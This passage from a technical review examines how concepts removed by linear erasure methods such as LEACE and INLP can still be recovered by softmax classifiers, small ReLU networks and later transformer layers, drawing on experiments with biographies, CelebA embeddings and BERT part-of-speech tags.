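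With enough classes, the assumption is easy to meet on a fixed dataset. A classifier can give each stored vector xᵢ its own class, with weight vector xᵢ and constant −|xᵢ|²/2. The class of the stored vector nearest to the input then scores highest, so each distinct vector in the dataset gets its own label. If no woman and man share the same vector, a lookup table from labels to genders makes no errors on that data. This method memorises the dataset and may fail for new people. The practical question is whether a few regions are enough to recover gender from biographies the classifier has not seen.

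### From 2 to 64 adversarial labels

Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell tested this by repeating their adversarial experiment on the gender-erased biography vectors with 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 labels. The network's first part was now a softmax classifier, and its second part was again a logistic regression predicting gender. They trained the network for 25,000 batches of 2,048 biographies, or about 200 passes through the training set. The second part received all the softmax probabilities during training, but only the most probable label when tested on held-out biographies.

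The leakage was modest with two labels, but with four to eight, the labels contained almost all the information about gender. Imperfect linear erasure can hardly explain the jump, since a two-label classifier could also use any linear information left behind. The vectors must still have contained gender in a nonlinear form, and a few regions with flat boundaries were enough to extract it.

As in the two-label test, these adversarial labels are not professions, and the paper reports no other test with more than two labels. The result shows that a classifier of this form can leak an erased concept completely, but not how much a classifier trained on professions leaks. This is not a new kind of attack, since anyone who holds the vectors can train a nonlinear probe on them.

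### Whether a second classifier is a fair test

Belrose and colleagues respond to the result in a footnote to *LEACE*. They accept that softmax probabilities can leak the erased information if another classifier is stacked on top, and add that "this setup is not linear".

This is a correct defence of the theorem. Linear guardedness concerns predictors of the form Ax + b, and a predictor that exponentiates its scores or picks the largest one does not have that form.

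The reply is weaker for the fairness uses that motivate much of this work. A company that classifies biographies acts on the labels. A recruiter or auditor who sees those labels next to people's genders can already carry out the second stage, which can be as simple as counting the share of women under each label.

The first classifier can treat the groups unequally even if nobody uses its decisions to infer Z. In the four-point example, everyone with Z = 1 gets label A or C and everyone else gets B or D, so the L1 gap between the groups is 2, the largest possible value. Proposition 4.4 limits the gap for two labels but does not extend to more, because the inputs that receive a given label no longer lie on one side of a single boundary.

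### An ordinary classifier with 28 professions

A classifier can leak the concept completely, even without adversarial training, if its task labels happen to line up with the concept. For example, 28 equally common professions could have erased vectors at 28 evenly spaced points on a circle around the origin, with all-female and all-male professions alternating. The women's points and the men's points each form a regular 14-sided polygon centred at the origin, so the group means are equal.

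A line cuts the circle into two arcs, and within either arc the numbers of female and male professions differ by at most one. The best linear rule therefore predicts gender correctly for 15 of the 28 professions, or 53.6%, and Proposition 4.4 limits the L1 gap of any two-class classifier to about 0.14. But a softmax classifier whose 28 weight vectors point at the 28 professions labels every profession correctly. Each label reveals the person's gender, so the L1 gap is 2.

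Real professions are mixed, so accurate labels reveal much less about gender than adversarial labels, which allow near-complete recovery. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) provides a baseline without erasure for 16 open language models, which assigned one of the 28 occupations to each of 30,000 biographies. It reports the total variation distance between the predicted occupations of women and men, which is half the L1 gap. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, which was 47.1% accurate, the distance was 28.3%. If women and men count equally, the best possible guess of gender from one such label is right about 64% of the time. For SmolLM2-1.7B, which was only 28.7% accurate, the distance was 13.3%, and the best guess is right 57% of the time.

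Several studies have erased gender and then applied an ordinary profession classifier. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel and colleagues retrained their 28-class profession classifier on the BERT vectors after INLP. The gap between its rates of correctly classifying women and men (root mean square over professions) fell from 0.184 to 0.095, and the correlation between each profession's gap and its share of women fell from 0.883 to 0.470. Accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

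Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, found a smaller effect with a BERT model they had fine-tuned to predict professions. Applying LEACE before the unchanged final layer reduced the gap in correct-recognition rates from 14.2 to 12.1 points and accuracy only from 81.3% to 81.1%. In *Iterative Multilingual Spectral Attribute Erasure* (2025), which compared three linear erasers on biographies in several languages, the reduction in bias also depended on the language model that produced the vectors.

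The remaining gaps are not clear evidence of leakage through the choice of the highest score. They are differences between women and men in the same profession, and equal means over the whole dataset do not guarantee equal means among nurses or among surgeons. Even a purely linear score could therefore favour one gender within a profession. A direct test would train an observer to guess gender from the predicted professions, before and after erasure, and compare its guesses with those of an observer who knows the true professions. Neither study reports such a test.

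*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) acknowledges that a downstream model may infer a linearly guarded concept indirectly. Its additional checks, which use nonlinear probes and probes within each task class, again test the edited vectors rather than a classifier's labels.

### A language model's output layer

The output layer of a language model is a softmax classifier with one class for each vocabulary entry, usually tens of thousands. *Amnesic Probing* assumes that this layer cannot recover a linearly erased property. That assumption therefore holds for the layer's logits but not for the word it predicts.

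Linear guardedness still constrains comparisons between two fixed words. The softmax divides every probability by the same sum, which cancels in a ratio, so the log odds of "he" against "she" are a linear function of the vector that enters the output layer. Holstege and colleagues measured these odds after prompts such as "The plumber wanted that". They gave each profession one score for how strongly stereotypes link it to men and another for factual gender, as in "waiter" and "waitress". In Llama 2 7B, each extra unit of the stereotype score multiplied the odds of "he" by 3.59. After they applied LEACE to the last layer, the factor was 0.85, where 1 means no dependence. The factor fell from 3.84 to 0.88 in Llama 2 13B and from 3.98 to 0.88 in Llama 3 8B. They fitted the erasers on 219 professions and tested them on 101 others, so the near-removal carried over to new professions.

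Equal average log-odds still do not determine how often "he" is the more likely word, and they constrain which word is most likely in the whole vocabulary even less.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part-of-speech tags from BERT's final vectors. Linear classifiers then did at most one point better than always guessing the most common tag, which is right 31.76% of the time. Yet the word-prediction layer still predicted 61.92% of the words correctly, and a dictionary would give the right part of speech for most of those. Some words, such as "run", have several tags, but they are too few to close a gap of 30 points. Predicting a word and looking up its part of speech therefore recovers much of the information that the linear classifiers could not find.

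BERT was given the words it had to predict in this test, so its vectors still identified many of them after erasure. A word's identity nearly determines its part of speech, so each word's region of the space holds mostly one tag, even though the output layer wasn't trained to detect parts of speech. This is close to the K-Voronoi assumption. The drop in word accuracy after erasure therefore doesn't measure how BERT would perform with no part-of-speech information.

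The evidence is weaker when BERT has to infer a hidden word from its context. There, erasure lowered word accuracy from 56.98% to 33.28%, and looking up parts of speech in a dictionary for the correct predictions alone barely beats always guessing the most common tag. Elazar and colleagues examined 12,700 positions where the hidden word was a determiner, a conjunction or a punctuation mark. BERT predicted a noun or verb at 200 of them before erasure and at 3,982 afterwards. It still predicted something other than a noun or verb at more than two thirds of the positions, but some of those predictions would occur even if the output carried no information about part of speech.

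## A nonlinear classifier on erased face embeddings

A softmax classifier computes linear scores and picks the highest, which is its only nonlinear step. A neural network with a hidden layer also applies a nonlinear function to each of its first linear scores, then computes new linear scores from the results. Anyone who receives erased vectors can train a small network like this, and very few hidden units can be enough to recover a concept that LEACE has erased.

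### Two hidden units

A common choice of nonlinear function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so ReLU(s) = max(0, s). Suppose a network receives the four-point example and has two hidden units, h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ − x₂):

| Point | Z | x₁ + x₂ | h₁ | h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
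| (1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The hidden vectors average (1, 1) where Z = 1 and (0, 0) where Z = 0. Because these means differ, the equal-means theorem implies that the hidden layer does not linearly guard Z, although its input does. A linear probe on the hidden layer can classify every point correctly by computing h₁ + h₂ − 1, which is +1 where Z = 1 and −1 where Z = 0.

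A single unit is enough to break the guarantee, since h₁ averages 1 in one group and 0 in the other. But h₁ only separates (1, 1) from the other three points, so a probe on h₁ alone is 75% accurate, the same as the best two-class linear classifier.

The construction works because ReLU(s) = (s + |s|)/2. When the group means are equal, every linear score s has the same average in both groups, but the average of |s| can still differ. Here x₁ + x₂ averages 0 in both groups, while its absolute value averages 2 where Z = 1 and 0 where Z = 0. The ReLU turns this difference in spread into a difference in means, which a linear probe can detect.

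The same argument extends to any distribution with a finite mean. Let s be a linear score and t a threshold. As t increases, the average output of the unit ReLU(s − t) falls at a rate equal to the share of inputs whose score exceeds t, so these averages determine the whole distribution of s. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, the distributions of all linear scores determine the distribution of the vectors. If every ReLU unit had the same average in both groups, the two groups would therefore have identical distributions, and X and Z would be independent. So whenever an erased representation still contains any information about Z, at least one ReLU unit has different group means, though the difference may be tiny and training may not find the unit.

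Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, observed this mechanism in a large image encoder, DINOv2. They used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds placed on land or water backgrounds, and treated the background as the concept. They applied LEACE at the ninth layer while training the whole encoder to tell landbirds from waterbirds. At that layer, a new linear probe for the background reached an AUROC of 0.59, but a nonlinear probe stayed above 0.98. Within two more layers, linear probes could read the background again.

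The two background groups had the same mean at the ninth layer, but their covariance matrices had different orientations. The same is true of the two groups in the four-point example, where the covariance between x₁ and x₂ is +1 when Z = 1 and −1 when Z = 0. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues left open whether gradient training could get around a linear constraint by encoding a concept nonlinearly. In this case it could, and Fel and colleagues found that training strengthens the nonlinear code when they refit the eraser during training.

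*A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) reports a similar recovery after LEACE removed a measure of an object's spatial extent from an encoder. One attention sub-layer later, a linear probe predicted that measure with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.909, compared with 0.912 without erasure. The experiment does not establish whether the encoder recomputed the erased feature or formed a different one.

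### Probes on CelebA

He and colleagues measured how much a small network can recover from ordinary image embeddings, the vectors that an encoder outputs for whole images. They used CelebA, a set of 202,599 photographs of 10,177 people, each labeled for 40 yes-or-no attributes such as smiling, wearing eyeglasses or having blond hair. These attributes can stand in for more sensitive ones because they are numerous and visible in the image.

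Four frozen encoders turned each photograph into 768 numbers. CLIP and SigLIP had been trained to match images with text, DINOv2 to match the outputs of another version of itself, and MAE to reconstruct hidden parts of images. He and colleagues then chose 100 pairs of attributes, each with one attribute to erase and one to use as a downstream task, and kept the 85 pairs for which every test set contained at least 100 images of each combination. The 85 pairs come from only 34 attributes, and because LEACE doesn't use the task attribute, pairs that erase the same attribute largely repeat the same test.

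He and colleagues split the data by person, keeping each person's photographs together. They set aside a fifth of the people for exploratory work and divided the other 8,142 into five folds for the main test. In each round they held out one fold for testing and split the remaining people into two parts. They fitted LEACE on the larger part and trained two attackers on the smaller one. One attacker was a logistic regression. The other was a network with two hidden layers of 256 and 64 ReLU units, and they averaged its predictions over three training runs. They also trained a linear probe on the photographs used to fit LEACE and tested it on those same photographs.

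| Probe for the erased attribute | People in the test photographs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Those used to fit LEACE | 0.500 |
| Linear | New | 0.538–0.554 |
| Small neural network | New | 0.863–0.903 |

The ranges cover the four encoders, averaged over the 85 pairs.

A flexible probe can sometimes succeed by memorising its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), as summarised in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), proposed a check for this with language data. They gave each distinct word a random label, the same at every occurrence, and subtracted the probe's accuracy on these labels from its accuracy on the real task. The split by person addresses the equivalent problem for faces. If photographs of one person appeared in both training and testing, a network could identify him and use a memorised label, such as whether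 he has a beard. The split prevents this because nobody in the test photographs appears in the training set.

### Why a score of exactly 0.5 is no evidence

The linear probe had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 for every pair, fold and encoder on the photographs used to fit LEACE. LEACE makes the group means equal on these photographs, so the best logistic regression gives every face the same score. The AUROC counts ties as half, which gives 0.5.

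If LEACE is implemented correctly, a linear probe must score 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser, even if the eraser is useless on other data. Suppose someone fits LEACE on two photographs, one of a person smiling and one of a person not smiling. The eraser moves both vectors to their midpoint, so a linear probe on those photographs scores 0.5. On all other photographs, the eraser deletes a single direction that reflects every difference between the first two faces, so smiling may remain almost as readable as before. An in-sample linear probe can therefore reveal a bug in the code, but it provides no evidence about new people or nonlinear probes.

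### Estimation error on new people

On new people, the linear attacker did slightly better than chance because LEACE removes the difference between the group means in a sample, and the difference in the wider population is slightly different.

He and colleagues estimate the size of the error in whitened coordinates, where every direction has a variance of about one within each group. Let δ be the true difference between the group means, and let δ̂ = δ + ξ be the estimate from n photographs, of which a share p have the attribute. The two group means have variances of about 1/(pn) and 1/((1 − p)n) in each coordinate, so each coordinate of ξ has a variance of about 1/(np(1 − p)). The eraser deletes the direction of δ̂. Since δ = δ̂ − ξ, the part of the true difference that survives is the part of −ξ at right angles to δ̂. With d coordinates in total, its squared length is about

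(d − 1) / (np(1 − p))

This quantity does not depend on δ, provided that δ is large compared with ξ. A strongly encoded attribute therefore leaves no larger residue than a weakly encoded one. If the groups follow normal distributions, a linear score along the residue has an AUROC of

Φ(√((d − 1) / (2np(1 − p))))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

In the CelebA experiment, d is 768 and n is about 93,000. The formula gives 0.55 for an attribute that half the photographs share and 0.62 for one that only 5% have, because the mean of a small group is harder to estimate. He et al. treat the formula as a rough upper estimate, since a real attacker must also estimate the direction of the residue from limited data. The measured averages of 0.538 to 0.554 are consistent with this. For the evenly split attribute, the formula gives 0.52 with ten times as many photographs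 and 0.89 with only 1,000, although its approximations are cruder at that size.

*A Rank-One Bypass of Fixed Linear Erasure* (2026) reports another failure on held-out data. Accuracy was still 58.5% to 59.8% after erasure, even though the eraser was fitted in double precision, which keeps rounding errors small.

### Nonlinear signal that the guarantee never covered

More data would not close the much larger gap between the linear attacker and the network. The linear attacker beat chance by 0.04 to 0.05, while the network beat it by 0.36 to 0.40. The network can also use the linear information that remains after erasure, but there is too little of it to explain most of the network's success. The rest comes from differences between the groups that remain even when their means are equal. LEACE would leave these differences in place even with unlimited data, and a ReLU layer can make them linearly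 detectable. After LEACE, attackers who also knew the task label kept 91.5% to 97.3% of the advantage over chance that they had on the original vectors.

Mathieu Pont and Christoph Garth found the same pattern in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, with four datasets and a different kind of probe. They reduced each representation to 128 dimensions, applied an eraser and trained a network with one to three hidden layers to predict the concept. They measured leakage as twice the balanced accuracy minus one, expressed as a percentage, so a constant guess scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 100.

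| Dataset | Erased concept | Linear probe, before erasure | Nonlinear probe, before erasure | Nonlinear probe, after LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 80.2 | 79.8 | 74.6 |
| Biographies of surgeons and nurses | Gender | 98.5 | 98.9 | 98.1 |
| Dial Mention (tweets) | Dialect | 54.6 | 56.0 | 55.1 |
| Jigsaw (online comments) | Mention of gender or sexual orientation | 41.6 | 42.8 | 36.0 |

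Although the nonlinear probes had almost no advantage over the linear ones before erasure, the vectors contained the same information in several forms. Removing the linear form therefore barely affected a probe that could use the others. After erasure, the linear leakage was below 10 in the setting that Pont and Garth tested.

On the biographies, a nonlinear probe could still predict gender from the BERT vectors of surgeons and nurses after LEACE with 99% balanced accuracy, which corresponds to a leakage of 98.1. This helps explain why an adversarial classifier with four to eight labels recovered almost all the information about gender. RLACE produced nearly the same nonlinear leakage as LEACE on all four datasets. INLP lowered it somewhat further, and some erasers that aim at full statistical independence lowered it much more but often reduced accuracy on the main task. All these figures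 are lower estimates, because a better probe might recover more.

He and colleagues cite two earlier studies of text in which an attribute could still be recoverable after its apparent removal. Elazar and Goldberg (2018) studied adversarial removal, in which an encoder is trained against a classifier that predicts the attribute. Gonen and Goldberg (2019) studied methods for removing gender bias from word embeddings.

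### Whether a model trained for another task would use it

He and colleagues trained their network to find the erased attribute. A classifier trained to detect eyeglasses would not obviously learn to extract gender from the covariances. This difference matters little for privacy, where the threat is someone who trains a probe to recover the attribute. It does matter for fairness and interpretability, where the question is whether a model trained for another task relies on the concept.

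Several studies support the objection. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that sentence representations can encode linguistic properties that the main task does not need. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* trained a new prediction layer to recognise race from chest X-rays, using the features of a network trained only on everyday photographs. The AUROC was 0.77 to 0.79, almost the same as with a network trained to detect disease from X-rays (0.78 to 0.80). Even features from a network with random weights gave 0.67 to 0.75. The random network had learned nothing, so a probe's success on its features cannot show that the network had learned to use race.

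A more direct approach is to remove an attribute and measure how much performance on the main task drops. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* did this with 230,697 X-rays. A linear probe could predict a patient's sex with an AUROC of 0.942, but removing sex from the embeddings lowered the AUROC for predicting medical findings by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to predict, with an AUROC of 0.774, but removing it lowered the AUROC for findings by 0.018, the largest drop of the 24 attributes. The strength of the association between an attribute and a finding explained about half of the variation in these drops. The removal was linear, however, so the small drop for sex does not show that a nonlinear classifier would not use it.

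Fel and colleagues showed that a network can stop relying on a concept that a linear probe can still detect. In their Waterbirds training set, every landbird appeared on land and every waterbird on water. A classifier with ordinary training was only 51.6% accurate on the worst combination of bird and background. They then trained the classifier with a penalty on changes in its output along the background direction. Some versions of the penalty raised accuracy on the worst combination to at least 93%, while the original linear probe still identified the background almost perfectly.

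*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* argues in the other direction, that encoding demographic attributes leads to unfairness. Its researchers froze disease classifiers, trained new output layers on their features, and found considerable information about age, race and sex. The classifiers also performed unequally across groups. This combination would be expected if the classifiers used these attributes, but unequal data quality could also produce it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) argues more generally that a successful probe does not show that a model uses the information the probe recovers, and cites the removal experiments of Elazar and colleagues.

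Removing a concept with LEACE cannot settle whether a nonlinear model uses it. Unchanged answers may only mean that the model used the concept in a nonlinear form, and the same is true of the BERT experiments of Elazar and colleagues.

A better test changes the concept in the input and keeps everything else the same. Fel and colleagues could do this because their test set shows each of 256 birds on both land and water backgrounds. If a classifier calls the same bird a landbird on grass and a waterbird on a lake, it is using the background. A similar test on faces would train a network on LEACE-erased vectors to predict one attribute, such as smiling, then compare its scores on pairs of images that differ only in the erased attribute. If the scores differed by more than they do for comparable edits to irrelevant features, the network would be using information about the erased attribute that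 LEACE had left behind.

Until someone runs such a test, the available evidence suggests that a nonlinear classifier is most likely to recover an erased concept when the concept helps predict the task label. Training leads a classifier to use any feature that helps predict the label. Removing an attribute from the chest X-ray embeddings reduced performance more when the attribute was more strongly associated with the finding, and the ordinary Waterbirds classifier relied on a background that matched the label perfectly in training.

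## The remaining layers of a frozen language model

Researchers who erase a concept from a language model usually do no further training. They edit the vectors at one layer, run the remaining layers unchanged and look at the predictions. Those layers form a nonlinear network, like the one that recovered erased attributes from face embeddings, but they were trained before the erasure. Since they weren't trained to find what remains of the concept, they recover it only if their existing computations happen to do so.

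Equal group means at one layer limit what linear functions of that layer's vectors can recover, but a language model applies nonlinear functions almost immediately. BERT and most later language models are transformers, which keep one vector for each token (a word or part of a word) and update it in a series of blocks. Each block applies three nonlinear steps. It normalises the vectors by rescaling each one by its own size, then uses attention to mix in information from other tokens, and then transforms the result with a feed-forward network that has a hidden layer.

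Later layers can also recover erased information through attention, with little reliance on nonlinearity. The eraser stops a linear predictor from reading a token's part of speech from that token's own vector. In "she went for a run", the erased vector for "run" may no longer mark it as a noun, but the vector for "a" can still indicate that a noun is coming. The next block's attention can copy that information into the vector for "run".

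### Part of speech at one layer of BERT

In the amnesic probing results described so far, only BERT's word-prediction layer came after the erasure. Elazar and colleagues also applied INLP at each earlier layer, ran the rest of BERT on the edited vectors, and trained a new linear probe on every later layer.

When BERT could see the words, its later layers largely restored coarse part-of-speech tags that had been erased early. After an erasure at any of the first seven layers, probes on later layers were only 5.72 to 12.69 points less accurate than on the unedited network. After an erasure in the second half, they were 16.57 to 46.39 points less accurate. When BERT had to guess a hidden word from its context, early erasures were harder to recover from than late ones. After an erasure at the second layer, later probes reached only 32.7% to 42.1% accuracy, compared with 31.76% for always guessing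 the most common tag. This is probably because many layers can derive a visible word's tag again from the word itself, whereas a hidden word's tag has to come from context.

Elazar and colleagues then measured how much each erasure hurt word prediction, compared with removing the same number of random directions. For visible words, erasing part of speech had its largest effect, 41 points, at layer 11. For hidden words, the effect was largest around layer 3 and at layer 12. Phrase boundaries had seemed useless at the last layer, but erasing them at layers 5 to 7 did hurt the prediction of hidden words. Finding no effect at one layer therefore does not show that the network never uses a concept.

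Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment with LEACE on visible words, erasing 18 part-of-speech tags from one layer at a time. LEACE removed 17 of BERT's 768 dimensions, while INLP removed 360. LEACE removed so few because the 18 tag indicators always add up to one, so their covariance with the vectors has a rank of at most 17. With LEACE, word prediction changed only mildly for erasures up to layer 8, and the largest drop came at layer 11. With INLP, the largest drop came at layer 6, but Belrose and colleagues considered that drop hard to attribute to part of speech because INLP had removed so many other dimensions.

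One study concluded that the causal effect of part of speech is concentrated in layer 11, but results from the recovery probes suggest another explanation. Erasing the tags early may do little harm because later layers restore them before the network needs them, while few layers remain to restore them after an erasure near the end. The curve of accuracy by layer would look the same under either explanation.

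Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the original test with visible words. They compared INLP, LEACE and mean projection, which deletes the directions between group means without whitening. The control for each eraser removed the same number of random directions as that eraser did. Accuracy without erasure was again 94.12%.

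| Erased property | After INLP | INLP's random control | After LEACE | LEACE's random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse part of speech | 72.95% | 90.21% | 90.18% | 93.95% |
| Fine part of speech | 14.6% | 4.86% | 70.96% | 94.01% |
| Syntactic dependency | 8.74% | 4.67% | 86.82% | 93.71% |

Removing random directions hurt BERT more than INLP did for fine part of speech and syntactic dependency (a word's grammatical role in the sentence), so the INLP drops are not evidence that BERT uses those properties. LEACE and mean projection each did more harm than their controls in all three cases.

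In a second control, taken from the original study, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues gave the word-prediction layer the true labels as extra input and retrained it. If erasure had destroyed only the property, accuracy should return. After LEACE it rose to between 96.58% and 96.83%. After INLP it reached only 87.06% for syntactic dependency, so INLP had removed other information as well. (Recovery can exceed 94.12% because the labels help even an unedited model.)

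Erasing coarse part of speech lowered performance by about 4 points with LEACE and 21 with INLP. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the difference to LEACE's greater precision, since it removed 12 directions and INLP removed 240. That probably explains much of the difference, but LEACE also leaves more of each word's identity in place, and the model can still recover the part of speech from it. The smaller drop may therefore partly reflect less complete removal.

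### Concept scrubbing

If later layers can restore a concept, an obvious remedy is to erase it again at every layer. INLP removes too many dimensions for this, and Belrose and colleagues write that applying it to several layers makes a transformer's output collapse into gibberish. LEACE changes each layer much less, and they use it in a procedure called concept scrubbing:

1. Run a large sample of labelled text as far as the input of the first block.
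2. Fit LEACE to those vectors and their labels.
3. Apply this eraser to the vectors and run the edited vectors through the block.
4. Fit a new eraser to the vectors that come out, apply it, and continue in the same way to the last block.

Erasers that are all fitted on the unedited model can fail when switched on together, because each erasure changes the vectors that later layers produce. Suppose the group means at the second layer differ by (1, 1) in the unedited model. The first coordinate is copied from information that the first layer encodes linearly, and the second layer computes the other coordinate afresh. Erasing the concept at the first layer removes the difference in the copied coordinate, so the means at the second layer now differ by (0, 1). A projection fitted to the unedited model deletes the direction (1, 1), which turns (0, 1) into (−½, ½). The group means still differ,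 so a linear probe can find the concept. *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations* (2024) gives the same reason for scrubbing speech-recognition models one layer after another.

In 2023, Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from LLaMA and Pythia language models, using labels from a tagging program. They used about 4.2 million tokens to fit the erasers and the same number for testing. They placed each eraser just after the normalisation at the start of a block. In one control, they deleted a random subspace of the same rank at every layer. They also tried spectral attribute removal (SAL), an older eraser that equalises the group means without correcting for correlations between coordinates.

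The results are in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode one byte of text using the model's predictions. Lower values are better.

| Condition | LLaMA 7B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Random subspace erased | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Part of speech erased with LEACE | 1.73 | 3.57 |
| Part of speech erased with SAL | 3.24 | 4.17 |
| Token frequencies only | 2.90 | 2.66 |

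For LLaMA 7B, the increase from 0.69 to 1.73 means the typical probability the model gave to the correct next byte fell from 62% to 30%. The last row is a unigram baseline, which predicts tokens only from how common they are. Scrubbing raised the loss slightly more for the larger LLaMA models, to 1.84 for the 13B model and 1.96 for the 30B model, although both had a lower loss than the 7B model before erasure.

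Belrose and colleagues take this as strong evidence that language models rely on linearly encoded part-of-speech information. The size of the effect is harder to interpret because scrubbed Pythia predicted text much worse than the unigram baseline. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information and used the rest well would not do worse than one that ignores context, so some of the damage must come from giving each block vectors unlike any it received in training.

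The SAL row supports this. SAL and LEACE both leave the groups with equal means, so they give the same linear guarantee, yet LLaMA 7B needed 1.51 more bits per byte after SAL than after LEACE. Belrose and colleagues attribute the excess to damage to other features and note that SAL alone would have led them to overestimate the importance of part of speech. LEACE might also lead to an overestimate, though a smaller one, because even the smallest possible edit at each layer can remove useful information that is correlated with part of speech.

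### Why scrubbing every layer can still fail

The four-point example shows that a network can recover a concept after every erasure. Its first hidden layer has the two ReLU units from the previous section, whose output vectors average (1, 1) where Z = 1 and (0, 0) where Z = 0. Fitting LEACE to these hidden vectors removes the difference, which lies along the direction (1, 1). The vectors still vary along the other diagonal, which the score s = h₁ − h₂ measures:

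| Point | Z | Hidden vector | After LEACE | s | Next layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | (2, 0) | (1.5, −0.5) | 2 | (2, 0) |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | (0, 2) | (−0.5, 1.5) | −2 | (0, 2) |
| (1, −1) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| (−1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | (0, 0) |

After the erasure, both groups have the mean (0.5, 0.5), so the best logistic regression does no better than a constant guess. But s is ±2 in one group and 0 in the other. If the next layer has the units ReLU(s) and ReLU(−s), it outputs the original hidden vectors, and a linear probe can again predict Z perfectly.

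A network can repeat this layer after every eraser someone inserts. Each eraser works as the theorem guarantees, but the next layer undoes its effect. Even an eraser placed directly before the output layer may not help. For example, a softmax with scores s, −s and 1 predicts the third class exactly when Z = 0.

This network's weights were chosen to defeat scrubbing, unlike those of a language model trained to predict text. Belrose and colleagues also cite interpretability research in which networks encode features in linear subspaces, and suggest that linear erasure may therefore be enough in practice. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) supports this view for syntax. The researchers scrubbed syntactic information from models for translation and semantic parsing (turning sentences into formal representations of their meaning). Based on the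 results of removing all of it, they concluded that most of the syntax these models use is linearly encoded. The models became only slightly less accurate at translating content words one at a time, which needs no syntax, so the scrubbing had not damaged the vectors in general.

They also confirmed with linear probes that the syntax was gone, and inferred that nonlinear features should have a negligible effect. This does not follow, because linear probes would fail after LEACE whether or not nonlinear features remained. The evidence for their conclusion has to come from the models' performance.

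### Changed behaviour does not mean the concept is gone

It is easy to confuse the claim that erasing a concept changes a model's behaviour with the claim that the model no longer uses the concept afterwards, but either can be true without the other.

*A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* found that erasing a concept from a frozen transformer reduced its performance even though later layers could recover the concept. The model processes images and brightness measurements of galaxies, and the researchers used it to predict redshift, a proxy for distance. As described earlier, LEACE removed spatial extent after the first block, and a linear probe recovered it almost fully after the next attention step. The later blocks therefore still had access to the galaxy's size, but a linear probe for redshift at the end of the encoder had an R² of 0.865, compared with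 0.918 without erasure. A control eraser, fitted to shuffled labels, lowered the R² by only 0.011, so the recovered information was an imperfect substitute for what LEACE had removed.

Part of the recovery may be due to the researchers measuring extent on the average of all of a galaxy's token vectors. Attention weights tokens unequally, so it can pick up differences that cancel in a plain average.

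When later parts of a language model seem to make up for a removed component, researchers call it self-repair. A frozen network cannot do this by changing its weights. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that the apparent repair comes from a response that is present all along. It describes the effect of each later unit as own + γλ, where λ is the strength of the signal that the researcher changes and γ is a fixed slope. A unit with a negative slope always partly cancels the signal. Removing the signal also removes this cancellation, so the output changes less than the loss of the component alone would suggest. Behaviour may therefore change little after a concept is erased, even if the model normally uses that concept.

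### Removing one direction

Many experiments on language models remove only one direction, usually the one that a probe has learned. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) tested whether this removes the information, using small sequence models, including transformers, trained to track a changing state. In the parity task, the model reads a string of zeros and ones and reports after each digit whether the number of ones so far is odd. In another task, it reports how deeply brackets are nested.

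Jiang deleted the probe's direction at a layer and trained a new probe on the result. In the bracket task, the deletion lowered a four-layer transformer's accuracy by nearly a third, but the new probe was still 100% accurate. This can happen if a vector stores a value y twice, as (y, y), and both the original probe and the later layers read the first copy. Deleting that copy breaks the model but leaves the second intact. If the later layers read the second copy instead, deleting the first doesn't affect the model's output, so neither result shows whether the model needs y.

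The same problem arises when a model writes a concept in several places and someone removes a single direction at every layer. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) removed one direction at all 80 layers of a language model, because later layers could rewrite the component after a removal at one layer. The direction was associated with a type of response called a "derail" in the study. In one half of the data, derails fell from 21 to 9 out of 50, and in the other half from 23 to 5. Removing a random direction instead left 19 and 23. The direction clearly matters to the behaviour, but the procedure does not refit it as the layers change, so the surviving derails could come from the same information along another direction or from a separate cause.

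Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, found the opposite combination in Pythia-70M, which can recite the opening of a common software licence almost verbatim. They trained a probe to tell memorised texts from paraphrases and tested it on texts it had not seen. Its accuracy was 0.643 higher than that of a control probe, which separated two sets of unmemorised paraphrases. Removing the probe's direction reduced this advantage to 0.161 but barely affected recitation, which lost at most 0.116 nats (units of log-probability) per token. Rupa and Andy conclude that the direction is separable from the mechanism that recites the text. The result does not show this for every form in which the model might encode memorisation, since a quarter of the probe's advantage remained.

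### Larger erasures and a concept that survives them

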